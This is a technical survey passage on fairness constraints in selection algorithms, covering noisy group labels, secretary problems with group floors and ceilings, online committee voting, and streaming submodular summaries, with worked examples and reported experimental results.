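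They replace each label with a probability. Ten candidates who each have a 70% chance of belonging to a group count as seven members, whereas a quota based on each candidate's most likely label would count ten. The selector then maximizes the total score while keeping each group's expected count between its minimum and maximum, with a small margin on either side.

Finding the best selection under these limits is NP-hard, so Mehrotra and Celis first let the algorithm select fractions of items, which makes the problem easy. At most one item per group is selected as a fraction, and the algorithm rounds these fractions up, so it may select a few too many items.

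With K places, g groups and a margin of εK places, they prove that the result scores at least as high as the best selection under the true labels, and misses each floor or ceiling by at most g + 2εK places, with probability at least

1 − 4g × exp(−ε²K/3).

This guarantee is useful only for large selections. For two groups, 10,000 places and a margin of 5%, the probability is at least 99.8%, and the counts can be off by about a tenth of the places. For 100 places and a margin of 10%, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing. The case for using the method on short lists therefore depends on experiments.

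Mehrotra and Celis measure balance with what they call risk difference, where 1 is perfectly fair. When the target is equal shares, it is one minus the gap between the largest and smallest group shares in the selection. For other targets, they divide each group's share by its target, find the largest gap between the results, multiply that gap by the smallest target, and subtract the product from one. In the simulation above, quotas on guessed labels lowered risk difference from 0.81 to below 0.70, while the new method raised it above 0.92.

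The probabilities must also depend on scores. If group A tends to score higher than group B, the top scorers among people labeled B are especially likely to be mislabeled members of A. In a simulation with 2,000 candidates, Mehrotra and Celis flipped a growing share of the race labels at random. A version of their method that ignored scores fell to a fairness of 0.74, no better than unconstrained selection, while the full version stayed above 0.94.

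They also ran two tests on real data. One used search results for 41 occupations for which at least 80% of Google's images showed the same gender. The selector had to choose 100 of 500 images, half of them showing the less common gender for the occupation, and relied on software that guesses gender from faces. Risk difference rose from 0.48 without constraints to 0.86. At every level of balance, the method also had a higher utility ratio than the alternatives.

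The other test simulated a hiring site that guesses race from last names, using US census data on 151,671 names. Each candidate's score, a stand-in for previous salary, was drawn at random from the actual incomes of families of that race. The task was to choose 100 of 1,000 candidates, with equal numbers from four racial groups. Risk difference was 0.28 without constraints, 0.79 with quotas on guessed labels and 0.89 with the new method.

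In the hiring test, balancing the groups lowered the total score by up to 33%, a utility ratio of about 0.67. Unconstrained selection would have given some groups only about 7% of the places, so equal shares required nearly four times as many of their members. The scores were past incomes, so if past pay understates what some groups' members are worth to an employer, the true loss is smaller.

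## Choosing as items arrive: the diverse secretary algorithm

The standard model of online selection is the secretary problem, which dates from the 1950s. A known number of candidates, N, arrive in random order for a single job. The employer can compare each candidate with the earlier ones, but must hire or reject each one immediately and for good. The goal is to hire the best of all N.

The best strategy is to reject the first N/e candidates (about 37% of the pool, since e is about 2.718) and then hire the first one who is better than all of them. The employer uses the rejected candidates to learn what a good candidate looks like. If no later candidate is better, the employer hires the last candidate.

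To see where N/e comes from, suppose the warm-up has r candidates. The best candidate is equally likely to be in any position. If they are in position i, after the warm-up, the employer reaches them only if the best of the i − 1 earlier candidates was in the warm-up. Otherwise that earlier person would already have the job. The probability of this is r/(i − 1), so

chance of hiring the best = (r/N) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1)) ≈ (r/N) × ln(N/r).

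The result is largest when r = N/e, where it equals 1/e, or about 37%.

If an employer knows the distribution from which scores are independently drawn, the chance of hiring the best candidate rises to about 58%, according to *The Pareto Secretary Problem* (Cristi, Kong and Zhang, 2026). The paper also shows that the task gets easier when more candidates would be acceptable. If an employer has two independent criteria and wants anyone whom no other candidate beats on both, the chance of failure approaches zero as the pool grows.

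Researchers usually judge an online rule by its competitive ratio, which compares its expected result with the offline optimum in the worst case. The N/e rule guarantees a 1/e share of the best candidate's value. In *Additively Competitive Secretaries*, Mahdian, Mao and colleagues (2026) measure the difference instead of the ratio. When values lie between 0 and 1, the N/e rule's average loss can reach 0.632, while a newer class of rules has an average loss of at most 0.190. The N/e rule does badly when one candidate is worth 1 and the rest are worth almost nothing, because it misses that candidate 63% of the time.

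With K places to fill, the employer can keep the same warm-up and remember its K best scores. The expected total is still at least 1/e of the best possible total. Better rules exist for large K, and the fraction by which they fall short of the best total shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

### A threshold for each group

Stoyanovich and colleagues extend this problem by setting a minimum (floor) and maximum (ceiling) number of items to choose from each group. Their algorithm runs a separate secretary rule for each group's floor, and one more for the slack (the places not reserved by any floor).

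For a group with n_i items, the warm-up is the first n_i/e of them, rounded down. The algorithm records the best scores it sees there, as many as the group's floor, and uses them as the group's thresholds. It also records the best scores among the first N/e items of the whole stream, as many as the slack, and uses those as common thresholds. It then applies these tests to each item that arrives:

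1. If the group's warm-up is over and the group is below its floor, take the item if it beats the lowest of the group's thresholds, then delete that threshold. Take it regardless of score if the group has only just enough items left to meet its floor.
2. Otherwise, if the common warm-up is over, some slack remains and the group is below its ceiling, take the item if it beats the lowest common threshold. Delete that threshold and reduce the slack by one.
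3. Otherwise, take the item if its group is below its ceiling and the eligible items left in the stream are only just enough to fill the remaining places.

The paper's example has twelve items, six blue and six red. The selector must pick three, with one or two of each color. Each group's warm-up is two items, the common warm-up is four, and the slack is one.

| Position | Score | What the algorithm does |
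|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 6 (blue), 4 (red), 1 (blue) | Takes none; blue's threshold is 6 |
| 4 | 8 (blue) | Takes it for blue's floor; the common threshold is 8 |
| 5 | 3 (red) | Passes; red's threshold is 4 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 (blue), 2 (red), 1 (blue) | Rejects all three |
| 9 | 9 (red) | Takes it for red's floor |
| 10 and 11 | 5, 7 | Rejects both, because neither beats 8 |
| 12 | 5 | Takes it, because one place is still empty |

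The total is 22, while the best possible is 24, from the items scoring 9, 8 and 7. The algorithm missed the item scoring 7 because the item scoring 8 took a place and also set the common threshold for the next place. If the common threshold had excluded items already taken, it would have been 6, and the algorithm would have reached 24.

Stoyanovich and colleagues state that the algorithm keeps the 1/e guarantee for the items chosen to meet each floor. The guarantee requires items to arrive in random order, and the algorithm needs to know each group's size. They argue that an employer can know group sizes in advance because applicants declare their demographics when they apply. For a feed, the sizes would be forecasts. If the forecast for Spanish posts is too high, the algorithm keeps waiting for posts that never come and may select too few Spanish posts to meet the floor.

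### Keeping a waiting list

A second version of the algorithm puts items on hold instead of deciding immediately. It keeps a waiting list for each group, with room for as many items as the group's ceiling allows. Each list holds the group's best items so far, including those from the warm-up. The algorithm stops once enough items above the group's thresholds have arrived from every group with a floor and the lists together hold at least K items. It then runs the offline algorithm on the lists.

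In the twelve-item example, the algorithm stops after the ninth item, with scores of 8 and 6 on the blue list and 9 and 4 on the red list. It selects the items scoring 9, 8 and 6, for a total of 23.

This version falls short of the optimum only because it stops early. The best permitted selection takes only the top members of each group, up to that group's ceiling, and the lists would hold all of them if the algorithm read the whole stream. In the example, reading to the eleventh item would have brought the total to 24. The length of the warm-up therefore sets a trade-off between the score and the number of items the selector has to examine.

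The waiting lists can be short. One test selected two women and two men by net worth from the Forbes list of the richest Americans, using 100 random orders. With floors equal to ceilings, only four people were ever on hold. The waiting-list version often matched the best permitted selection when it had a full warm-up, and did substantially better than the version that decides on the spot.

The on-the-spot version did worst when it reached the end of the list and had to take whoever came last. These cases were bad enough that its accuracy (how close its total came to the best permitted total) tended to fall as it examined more people, while the waiting-list version's accuracy rose.

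Stoyanovich and colleagues then cut the warm-ups to a quarter and a sixteenth of their standard length. Accuracy was often about the same, and the algorithms examined fewer people. The researchers conclude that the standard length is conservative, particularly with a waiting list, and report similar trends on their other datasets. But for a small group, shortening can leave no warm-up at all. With only 27 women on the list, a full warm-up covers nine of them, and a sixteenth of that rounds down to zero, so the on-the-spot rule, as written, would take the first two women to arrive.

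The waiting-list version also stopped somewhat sooner when each group could deviate from equal shares. The researchers tested this with warm-ups an eighth of the standard length, selecting 20 of the world's 526 richest people from five country groups and 30 of 357 astronauts from ten groups of college majors. The effect was clearer for the billionaires than for the astronauts.

Small groups also make on-the-spot selection less predictable. In a synthetic pool of 10,000 items with ten places and proportional shares, the variance in accuracy depended on the size of the lower-scoring group:

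| Lower-scoring group's share of the pool | Variance in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.080 |
| 25% | 0.075 |
| 50% | 0.019 |

These figures probably describe accuracy within the lower-scoring group. At a 10% share, that group has one place, which contributes only about 5% of the best total, so the total could not vary this much. Accuracy probably varies more with one place because a single bad pick decides the group's result, while over five places it averages out. With a waiting list, the variance did not differ significantly.

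### Why one threshold for everyone fails

A simpler algorithm would use one warm-up and one set of thresholds for all groups. It would still meet every floor, but it could miss a group's best items. Suppose every member of group A scores below every member of group B, and the selection must include one of each. The warm-up would set the threshold from B's scores, so no member of A would beat it. To meet the floor, the algorithm would take the last member of A to arrive, regardless of its score.

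Stoyanovich and colleagues tested this on 5,000 A items, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and 5,000 B items, with scores from 0.5 to 1. They selected between 2 and 100 items, half from each group. With common thresholds, accuracy was lower for A than for B at every selection size. The A items at the end of the stream are a random sample, so they average about 0.25, while the best A items score almost 0.5. With separate thresholds, accuracy was about the same for both groups.

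An offline selector meets a group's floor with the group's strongest members, but an online selector with a common threshold meets it with members who are average for their group. An employer who judged the group by the online selector's hires would underestimate it.

### When scores are not comparable across groups

The algorithm above still compares scores across groups when it fills the slack. *Fairness and Bias in Online Selection* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2021) studies an employer who can rank candidates only within their own group. The employer has one job to fill, and candidates arrive in random order. For each group j, the employer has an estimate, p_j, of the probability that the group's best member is the best candidate overall.

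If the employer could see the whole pool, they would always hire the best member of the group with the highest p_j, even if that p_j was only slightly higher than the others. The best online rule is more balanced. It gives each group a starting time, expressed as a fraction of the stream. The employer hires the first candidate who arrives after their group's starting time and is the best so far in that group.

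For two groups with p_1 ≥ p_2, the starting times are

t_2 = 1 − p_2 and t_1 = t_2 × e^(p_2/p_1 − 1).

Suppose the best candidate is a woman with probability 60% and a man with probability 40%. The employer should start considering women after 43% of the stream and men after 60%. In a large pool, an employer who follows this rule hires a woman about 51% of the time, a man 23% and nobody 26%. This employer hires the best candidate overall about 26% of the time, compared with 22% for one who ignores the men and runs the ordinary secretary rule on the women.

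When k groups have equal probabilities, the algorithm starts accepting candidates from all of them at the same time, and the chance of hiring the best member of some group is at least k^(−1/(k−1)). This is 50% for two groups and 58% for three, compared with 37% for the ordinary rule within a single group. The chance rises because the employer has several acceptable candidates instead of one.

The starting times do not depend on group sizes. Correa and colleagues tested the rule on four groups with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 members and equal probabilities. The ordinary secretary rule, which ignores groups, chose almost only from the largest, while the new rule chose about equally from all four. The new rule also found the best member of a group 1.72 times as often as a rule that picks a group at random and searches only within it. In records of a Portuguese bank's phone calls, where the aim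 was to pick a client with a long call from one of five age groups, the ratio was 1.76.

The balance comes from the probabilities the employer supplies. Setting them equal means assuming that each group is equally likely to include the best candidate, even when one group has 10 members and another has 10,000. The rule also makes only one hire, so it balances the groups' chances over many uses rather than the mix of people in a single selection.

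### Fair chances for individuals

A warm-up disadvantages early arrivals. Under the ordinary secretary rule, the first 37% of candidates cannot get the job, however good they are. *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (2022) considers fairness to individual candidates and notes earlier work on secretary rules that give every position in the queue the same chance of being chosen, so nobody gains by arriving at a different time.

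Correa and colleagues achieve this in a second model, in which the employer knows the distribution of each candidate's value beforehand. The employer calculates how often the best fair offline rule would choose each candidate, then sets thresholds that accept each one at a fixed fraction of that rate. If the fraction is one half, the employer gets at least half the value that the offline rule would, in any fixed arrival order. If all values come from the same distribution and each group's target is its share of the pool, both the fraction and the guarantee rise to two thirds.

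Fairness lowers the average result under these rules mostly by leaving the job unfilled, which happens half the time under the first rule and a third of the time under the second. In a test with 50 candidates worth between 0 and 1, the second rule averaged 0.661, counting an unfilled job as zero, so the people it hired were worth about 0.99 on average.

*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) assigns each person a selection probability instead of using groups. Two candidates' probabilities may differ by no more than their scores do, with scores running from 0 to 1. The selector finds the probabilities that maximize the expected total score, then draws a random cohort so that each person is chosen with their assigned probability.

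For example, suppose four candidates score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and there are two places. The scores add up to 1.9, but the probabilities must add up to 2, so each candidate's chance of selection is their score plus 0.025. The expected total score is 1.3175, about 12% less than the 1.5 from taking the top two. A better pool can lower the expected total. If the weakest candidate's score rises to 0.3, the expected total falls to 1.2975, because the rule must raise that candidate's chance and lower the chances of stronger ones.

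Earlier work proved that no selector can satisfy this rule while deciding immediately, so Bairaktari and colleagues let candidates wait. Their algorithm sorts candidates into score bands of width ε and keeps a changing sample from each band. It holds at most about 2K + 1/ε people at a time, keeps differences in selection chances within ε of the limit, and loses at most K(ε + 2√ε) from the best expected total. For 100 places and ε = 0.01, it holds up to about 300 people and loses up to 21 points from a total of at most 100. The arrival order does not matter, and the selector does not need group labels or group sizes.

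The rule does not guarantee that any group will be represented. It assumes that the scores treat similar people similarly. If the scores understate one group by 0.3, its members' chances of being selected can be up to 30 percentage points too low.

### When the order may be hostile

Random order is a strong assumption. If candidates arrive from best to worst, the secretary rule rejects the best and ends up with the worst. Computer scientists guard against such cases by assuming adversarial order, in which candidates may arrive in whatever sequence is worst for the rule. The selector then cannot rely on a warm-up, because early candidates may be no guide to later ones.

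Zargari, Nekouyan and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee*, meet group floors when items arrive in adversarial order, without knowing the group sizes or the length of the stream. Their selector needs only the range of possible values in each group. It accepts the first members of each group, whatever their value, until the group reaches its floor. It then fills the remaining places with items that meet a value threshold, which starts at the lowest possible value and rises as places run out.

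Suppose values range from 1 to θ. Without floors, the best guarantee is 1/(1 + ln θ) of the offline optimum, or about 30% when θ is 10. Floors lower this guarantee, to 10% if they take up every place, because the selector may fill all the places with candidates worth 1 just before candidates worth 10 arrive. Zargari and colleagues acknowledge that accepting the first arrivals is unfair to better candidates who come later.

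They therefore also study a softer rule without fixed floors. For any alternative selection, it divides the total value each group would get there by what the group gets in the actual selection, and requires the average of these ratios to be at most β. The selector reserves part of its capacity for the groups and leaves the rest open to everyone. With two groups and values from 1 to 10, reserving all the capacity gives a β of about 5 and guarantees 10% of the best total. Reserving half gives a β of about 10 and guarantees 20%. Reserving none guarantees 30% but sets no limit on β.

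Knowing the group sizes can help even when people arrive in adversarial order. In *Diversity-Fair Online Selection*, Hu, Li and Wu (2025) consider a recruiter choosing a panel of at most K people to represent d attributes, such as age groups or skills. A person can have several attributes, and people have no quality scores. The recruiter knows exactly how many people with each attribute will arrive, and wants the least-represented attribute to have as many members as possible, on average over the recruiter's random choices.

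Part of the recruiter's capacity goes to people who have many underrepresented attributes at once. The rest protects any attribute that is about to run out of candidates, much like forced acceptance in the algorithm of Stoyanovich and colleagues. Hu and colleagues prove that this achieves at least

1/(4(2 + √2)√d)

of the offline optimum, and that no rule can improve on the order of 1/√d. If the counts may be even slightly wrong, the best possible guarantee drops to the order of 1/d. A recruiter can achieve 1/d with no counts at all, by picking one attribute at random and accepting the first K people who have it.

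This crude method has the better guarantee in most realistic cases. With four attributes, it ensures 25% of the optimum, while the formula above gives 3.7%. The formula gives a higher guarantee only when there are at least 187 attributes. Because the formula is a worst-case bound, the more careful method may still do better in practice. The careful method would also probably produce more balanced panels, since the crude method represents every attribute on average but can fill a given panel with people who share one attribute.

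### When the groups are the judges

A selection can also be unfair to the people it is meant to serve. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin (2025), in *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, study hiring by a committee whose members disagree. In their example, half of a mathematics department's hiring board are theoreticians and half are applied mathematicians. They have two places to fill from six candidates:

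| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoreticians' rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied mathematicians' rating | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Hiring the fourth and sixth candidates gives the highest total rating, 6, but gives the theoreticians nothing. Hiring the third and fourth lowers the total to 5 but satisfies both sides.

Voting theorists have a standard for this called extended justified representation. Roughly, if a group makes up a given share of the voters and agrees on enough candidates, at least one member must be as satisfied as the group's share of the places could have made them. Offline rules can meet this standard. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin prove that when voters rate candidates on a scale, no online rule can always meet it or even come reasonably close. An online rule must hire any candidate with enough support, in case nobody better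 comes along, so it can run out of places before the candidates whom everyone prefers arrive.

One of their rules works for any arrival order but gives a much weaker guarantee. Each of n voters gets K/n dollars, and a candidate costs one dollar. The board hires a candidate if the voters who like that candidate have at least a dollar left between them. If at least n/K voters all like the same candidate, the board is sure to hire someone that at least one of them likes. In the example, this rule hires the first two candidates, for a total of only 3.

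A second rule requires candidates to arrive in random order and their number to be known. It applies an offline voting rule to the first 1/e of them to form a reference committee, then hires later candidates who would displace its members. In the example, it hires the third and fourth candidates. When each voter approves of at most one candidate and the pool is large, the rule meets the full standard with probability at least (1/e)^K for K places. That is 13.5% for two places but only 0.7% for five, so the guarantee is of little use except for very small committees. In the researchers' experiments, a variant based on a different offline voting rule performed best.

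## Summaries of data streams: when value depends on coverage

A program that summarizes a stream of posts or records can usually drop an item it kept earlier, which an online selector cannot do. Choosing what to keep is difficult because the value of a summary depends on coverage and can't be found by adding up the values of its items.

*Balancing Utility and Fairness in Submodular Maximization* (Wang and Bonchi, 2022) gives an example with four items and twelve users, nine in group A and three in group B.

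| Item | Users it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 | 5 |
| 2 | A6, A7, A8, A9 | 4 |
| 3 | A6, A9, B1 | 3 |
| 4 | B2, B3 | 2 |

If we can select three items, top-k selection by the number of users each item covers picks items 1, 2 and 3. Together they cover only ten users, because item 2 already covers two of item 3's three users. Replacing item 3 with item 4 raises the total to eleven.

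Item 3 adds three users to an empty selection but only one to a selection that contains item 2. A value function f is submodular if an item's contribution never grows as the selection grows:

f(S + e) − f(S) ≥ f(T + e) − f(T)

whenever T contains everything in S and the item e is in neither. The difference f(S + e) − f(S) is the marginal gain of e. Coverage is also monotone, which means that adding an item never lowers it.

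The determinant score measures redundancy using a matrix of similarities between items. For two items with similarity 1 to themselves and s to each other, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 1 for unrelated items and 0 for identical ones. For three items with the same similarity s between every pair, it is 1 − 3s² + 2s³, which is 0.97 when s is 0.1 and 0.03 when s is 0.9. Adding a near-duplicate to a good selection therefore brings the determinant close to zero. Selectors usually maximize the logarithm of the determinant, which is submodular but not monotone. A weighted version can also include utility scores.

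### Reserving places while taking the largest gain

*Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization* (El Halabi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2020) combines submodular values with floors and ceilings. Each item belongs to one group, and the selector may take at most k items. If it always took the item with the largest marginal gain, it could run out of places before reaching every floor. The researchers therefore let it build only "extendable" sets, meaning sets it can still complete into a permitted selection.

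Checking this is easy. If the selector has n_i items from group i so far, the set is extendable when no group exceeds its ceiling and

max(n_1, floor_1) + max(n_2, floor_2) + … + max(n_d, floor_d) ≤ k.

The sum is the number of places already filled plus the number still needed to meet the floors. Subtracting it from k gives the slack from the offline algorithm of Stoyanovich and colleagues.

At each step, the greedy rule adds the item with the largest marginal gain among those that keep the set extendable. When values simply add up, this is the same as the offline algorithm and finds the best permitted selection. When value depends on coverage, it can miss the best selection. Suppose a digest needs one English and one Spanish article. One English article covers events 1 to 11, another covers events 12 to 21, and the only Spanish article covers events 1 to 10. The greedy rule adds the first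 English article, and the Spanish article then adds nothing, so the digest covers eleven events. The second English article and the Spanish one would have covered twenty.

El Halabi and colleagues prove that, for monotone functions, the greedy rule always achieves at least half the value of the best permitted selection. The proof pairs each item g in the greedy selection G with an item o in the best selection O, from the same group wherever possible. If a pair comes from different groups, G has more items from g's group than O does, and fewer from o's. Replacing g with o would therefore break no floor or ceiling, so o was available when the greedy rule chose g, and its gain at that point was no larger. Its gain on top of all of G is smaller still, or at most equal, because gains never grow. Adding up the pairs gives

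f(G) ≥ f(O and G together) − f(G) ≥ f(O) − f(G),

and so f(G) ≥ f(O)/2.

A slower offline method guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best value, or about 63%. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more, even without groups, so floors and ceilings do not make the problem harder to approximate. These guarantees compare a selection with the best one that meets the floors and ceilings, so they would hold even if balancing the groups greatly reduced the value.

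### One pass with a short memory

The greedy rule searches the whole pool at every step, which a streaming selector cannot do. El Halabi and colleagues solve this by proving that extendable sets form a matroid. A matroid is a family of allowed sets with two properties: every part of an allowed set is also allowed, and a smaller allowed set can always gain some item from a larger one and remain allowed. Permitted selections lack the first property, since removing an item can break a floor. Because extendable sets have both properties, the new method can use any existing streaming algorithm for matroids.

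The practical version uses an algorithm by Chakrabarti and Kale. When an item arrives, the algorithm records its marginal gain as its weight and applies these rules:

1. If adding the item keeps the set extendable, take it.
2. Otherwise, find the lowest-weight item whose removal would make room for it. Swap the two if the new item's weight is at least twice as large.
3. Otherwise, skip the item.

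Suppose a digest has three places, and at least one must go to a Spanish article.

| Arrival | Events it covers | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (English) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Take |
| 2 (English) | 3, 4 | 1 | Take |
| 3 (English) | 4, 5 | 1 | Skip, because the last place is reserved and the gain is not double that of article 2 |
| 4 (Spanish) | 1, 2 | 0 | Take, to meet the floor |
| 5 (English) | 6, 7 | 2 | Swap for article 2 |
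| 6 (Spanish) | 8 | 1 | Swap for article 4 |

The digest ends with articles 1, 5 and 6, which cover six events, the most that any permitted selection could.

The method also keeps a backup set for each group, which holds as many of the group's first arrivals as its floor requires. If the main selection ends below a floor, backups fill the gap. This never happens under Chakrabarti and Kale's rules, because adding an item from a group below its floor always keeps the set extendable, and no swap takes a group below its floor. The backups matter for algorithms that skip some arrivals at random.

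For monotone functions, adding backups cannot lower the value, so the method keeps the guarantee of whichever matroid algorithm it uses. With Chakrabarti and Kale's algorithm, it achieves at least 1/4 of the best permitted value, using memory that grows at most in proportion to k, however long the stream is. It evaluates the value function only twice per item.

Even with no groups, a one-pass algorithm that guarantees more than 1/2 needs memory proportional to the length of the stream. El Halabi and colleagues' algorithm can reach 1/2, but its memory grows roughly as k to the power k, which is ten billion when k is 10. *Streaming Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2021) gives a matroid algorithm that raises the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.3178 while still storing O(k) items.

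### When a required item destroys value

If the function is not monotone, filling a floor at the end can ruin the selection. El Halabi and colleagues show this with a stream of blue items and one red item that the selector must include. Each blue item is of kind A or B and adds 1 to the value of a selection without the red item. Adding the red item makes the B items worthless but doesn't change the value of the A items.

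Suppose there are 10 A items and 990 B items, the selector has eleven places, and the red item comes last. Until the red item arrives, nothing distinguishes A from B. A selector holding ten blue items has 0.1 A items on average, so its final value is about 0.1. The best selection contains all ten A items and has a value of 10, but only a selector that had stored nearly the whole stream could find it.

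The red item does so much damage because the selector has no alternative to it. El Halabi and colleagues measure this freedom by the excess ratio,

q = 1 − the largest value of floor_i/n_i over all groups,

where n_i is now the number of group i's items in the whole stream. In the example, the red floor is one and there is one red item, so q is 0. If there were 100 red items and the floor were still one, q would be at least 0.99, provided that blue had no floor.

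When q is high, choosing the backups at random limits how much value is lost by adding them. The selector keeps a random sample of each group, as large as the group's floor, so each item has at most a 1 − q chance of being added at the end. If the submodular function is never negative, the selection then keeps at least a fraction q of its value on average. With the best matroid algorithm available in 2020, this guaranteed q/5.82 of the best possible value, or about 17% when q is near 1. The 2021 algorithm raises that to about 19%. El Halabi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction q of the best value without memory proportional to the length of the stream.

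A summary is usually much smaller than its source, so q is usually close to 1. But a group with few members in the stream can have a low q even when the summary is tiny, and such groups are often the reason for setting floors.

### The cost in four tests

El Halabi and colleagues ran their algorithms on four datasets.

| Data | Value of a selection | Groups and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users | Number of users who are friends of someone selected | Age ranges, or body mass index categories, within 5 percentage points of their share of the data |
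| MovieLens, with 3,900 films and about a million ratings | 85% coverage of all films, 15% one user's predicted ratings | 18 genres, each between 0.8 and 1.4 times its proportional share |
| 5,000 records from the 1994 US Census | Logarithm of the determinant score | Five race categories, each within about 10% of its proportional share |
| 45,211 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank | How close each call is to the most similar selected call | Six age groups, each with 10% to 20% of the selection |

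The balanced selections were worth nearly as much as those from algorithms that ignored the groups, differing by less than 15% in every test. The bank test was the most demanding because clients aged 70 or over accounted for only 1.2% of the calls, and the floor gave them eight times that share of the selection.

Ignoring the groups produced badly unbalanced selections. The researchers count errors by adding up how far each group is below its floor or above its ceiling. On Pokec, a standard streaming algorithm made 150 errors when it selected 200 users. Swapping a member of an overfull group for a member of a short one fixes two errors, so correcting the selection would have taken at least 75 swaps. The same algorithm made 30 errors when it selected 70 bank calls.

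An algorithm that enforced the ceilings but not the floors still made 20 errors on Pokec with 200 users, and 100 on the Census data with 600 records. Ceilings prevent any one group from taking too many places, but the selector can still leave out a small group and give its places to the others.

The 15% figure measures loss relative to other algorithms, because the best possible selections were too hard to compute. In the Census test, it also depends on a constant that the researchers added to the logarithms to keep them from being negative. A larger constant would have made the same loss look smaller. The size of the guarantees is a poor guide to any of these results. With 600 Census records, q is about 0.89, so the theory guaranteed only about 15% of the best value.

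When the value is monotone, a floor should cause only modest losses. If the floor forces out m of group A's t members, the loss is at most m/t of the total value, for coverage as well as for added-up scores. Diminishing returns imply this limit when the m least useful of those t members are dropped, and adding members of the other group cannot lower the value.

### A second set of limits

Some selections have to obey limits beyond the groups' floors and ceilings. A list of films might need a minimum number from each genre and also have a maximum number from each decade. Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski (2025) study this problem in *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization*, for monotone functions and with every item available from the start. The additional limits can form any matroid.

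Even finding a good permitted selection is hard here, so earlier algorithms relaxed the floors. Of those that kept every ceiling, the best guaranteed almost a quarter of the optimal value but only half of each floor, rounded down. A floor of one therefore became zero, leaving the smallest groups unprotected.

The new algorithm lets the user choose a number ε between 0 and 1. It keeps every ceiling and the second set of limits exactly, gives each group at least 1 − ε of its floor on average, and has an expected value of at least 0.499ε of the best. At ε = 0.5, the guarantee is about the same as before, except that a group with a floor of one now has at least one member half the time on average. At ε = 0.1, every group gets at least 90% of its floor on average, but the guaranteed value falls to about 5% of the best.

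The algorithm starts with two selections, one chosen for high value without regard to the floors and one that meets every floor without regard to value. It then moves the first toward the second through a series of exchanges, each adding an item from a group that has fewer items in the first selection than in the second. Choosing the exchanges at random gives every such group the same chance of gaining an item, and stopping after a fraction 1 − ε of the exchanges preserves some of the first selection's original value.

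Mahabadi and colleagues tested three values of ε on data from a social network, bank calls and films. On the network and film data, all three settings gave higher values than both an older algorithm and a simple method that always meets the floors. The settings of 0.2 and 0.5 also came closer to meeting the floors than the older algorithm did. On the bank data, the older algorithm generally did better. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can meet every floor exactly and still guarantee a fixed share of the best value.

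### Minimums for users instead of items

A minimum for Spanish articles helps Spanish-speaking readers only if the articles are useful to them. Wang and Bonchi instead set a minimum on the average value each group of users receives. Their selector maximizes average value over all users, provided that the worst-off group's average is at least a fraction τ of the highest worst-group average that any selection of the same size could achieve.

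In the example with twelve users, suppose there are two places. The choice of τ determines which items the selector takes.

| τ | Items selected | Users covered | Group A covered | Group B covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| Above 0, up to 0.6 | 1 and 3 | 8 | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| Above 0.6 | 1 and 4 | 7 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

The price of fairness is 11% in the second row and 22% in the third, but it can approach 100%. Suppose the selector can choose only one of two items. The first is worth 1 to every user except one, who forms a group alone and gets nothing from it. The second is worth 0.01 to everyone. Any minimum group value above zero forces the selector to take the second item, which loses about 99% of the average value. A minimum on item counts could not cause such a large loss for a monotone function unless it replaced nearly the whole selection.

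Wang and Bonchi therefore offer algorithms whose guarantees depend on the data. On two random networks and a network of 3,980 researchers from five continents, the better algorithm's average coverage was up to 9% lower than an exact solver's, and a simpler algorithm's was up to 26% lower. The choice of τ mattered mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. Below that range, the selections were close to those made by ignoring the groups, and above it they were close to those made by considering only the worst-off group.

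### Quotas met on average

A selector that runs many times can also balance the groups over time. In *Beyond Submodularity*, Tang and Yuan (2023) assign a probability to each possible subset so that every group meets its quota on average. A digest with room for only one article could then run an English article half the time and a Spanish article the other half.

There are too many subsets to consider them all, so Tang and Yuan's algorithm gives each group a bonus for every item selected from it, finds a good subset for those bonuses, adjusts the bonuses, and repeats. After enough rounds, it has a manageable collection of subsets and works out how often to use each. When the value is monotone and submodular and the quotas count items, the resulting mix of subsets achieves about 63% of the best possible average value and meets every quota on average.

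That is no better than the 63% that the slower offline method guarantees while meeting floors every time. But randomizing can handle other kinds of quota, such as a minimum market share for each group of products, or a limit on the difference between any two groups' average benefits. It suits a feed that refreshes many times a day. A training set or a one-time report uses only one selection, which may leave a group out even if the quotas are met on average.

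### Keeping selected items far apart

Max-min diversification aims to select items so that the smallest distance between any two of them is as large as possible. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (Moumoulidou, McGregor and Meliou, 2020) was the first paper to combine this goal with an exact quota for each group. It illustrates the need for both with search results on Nobel laureates. Selecting four laureates only for their spread of ages can return all men, and requiring only two men and two women can return four people of similar age.

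Maximizing the total distance between items is easier to analyze but pushes the selection toward the edges of the data. When Moumoulidou and colleagues placed 14 bike stations among 30 possible sites in downtown Boston, maximizing total distance put them on the outskirts, while maximizing the smallest distance between any two stations spread them across the whole area.

Without quotas, starting with any item and repeatedly adding the one farthest from its nearest selected neighbor guarantees at least half the best possible distance. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than half unless P = NP. With quotas, the early guarantees got worse as the number of groups grew. *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (Ansari, Azizeddin and colleagues, 2026) removed that dependence for any fixed number of groups.

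| Guaranteed share of the best distance | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moumoulidou and colleagues, 2020 | 25% | 12.5% | 9% | 3% |
| Best before 2026 | 33% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Ansari and colleagues, 2026 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

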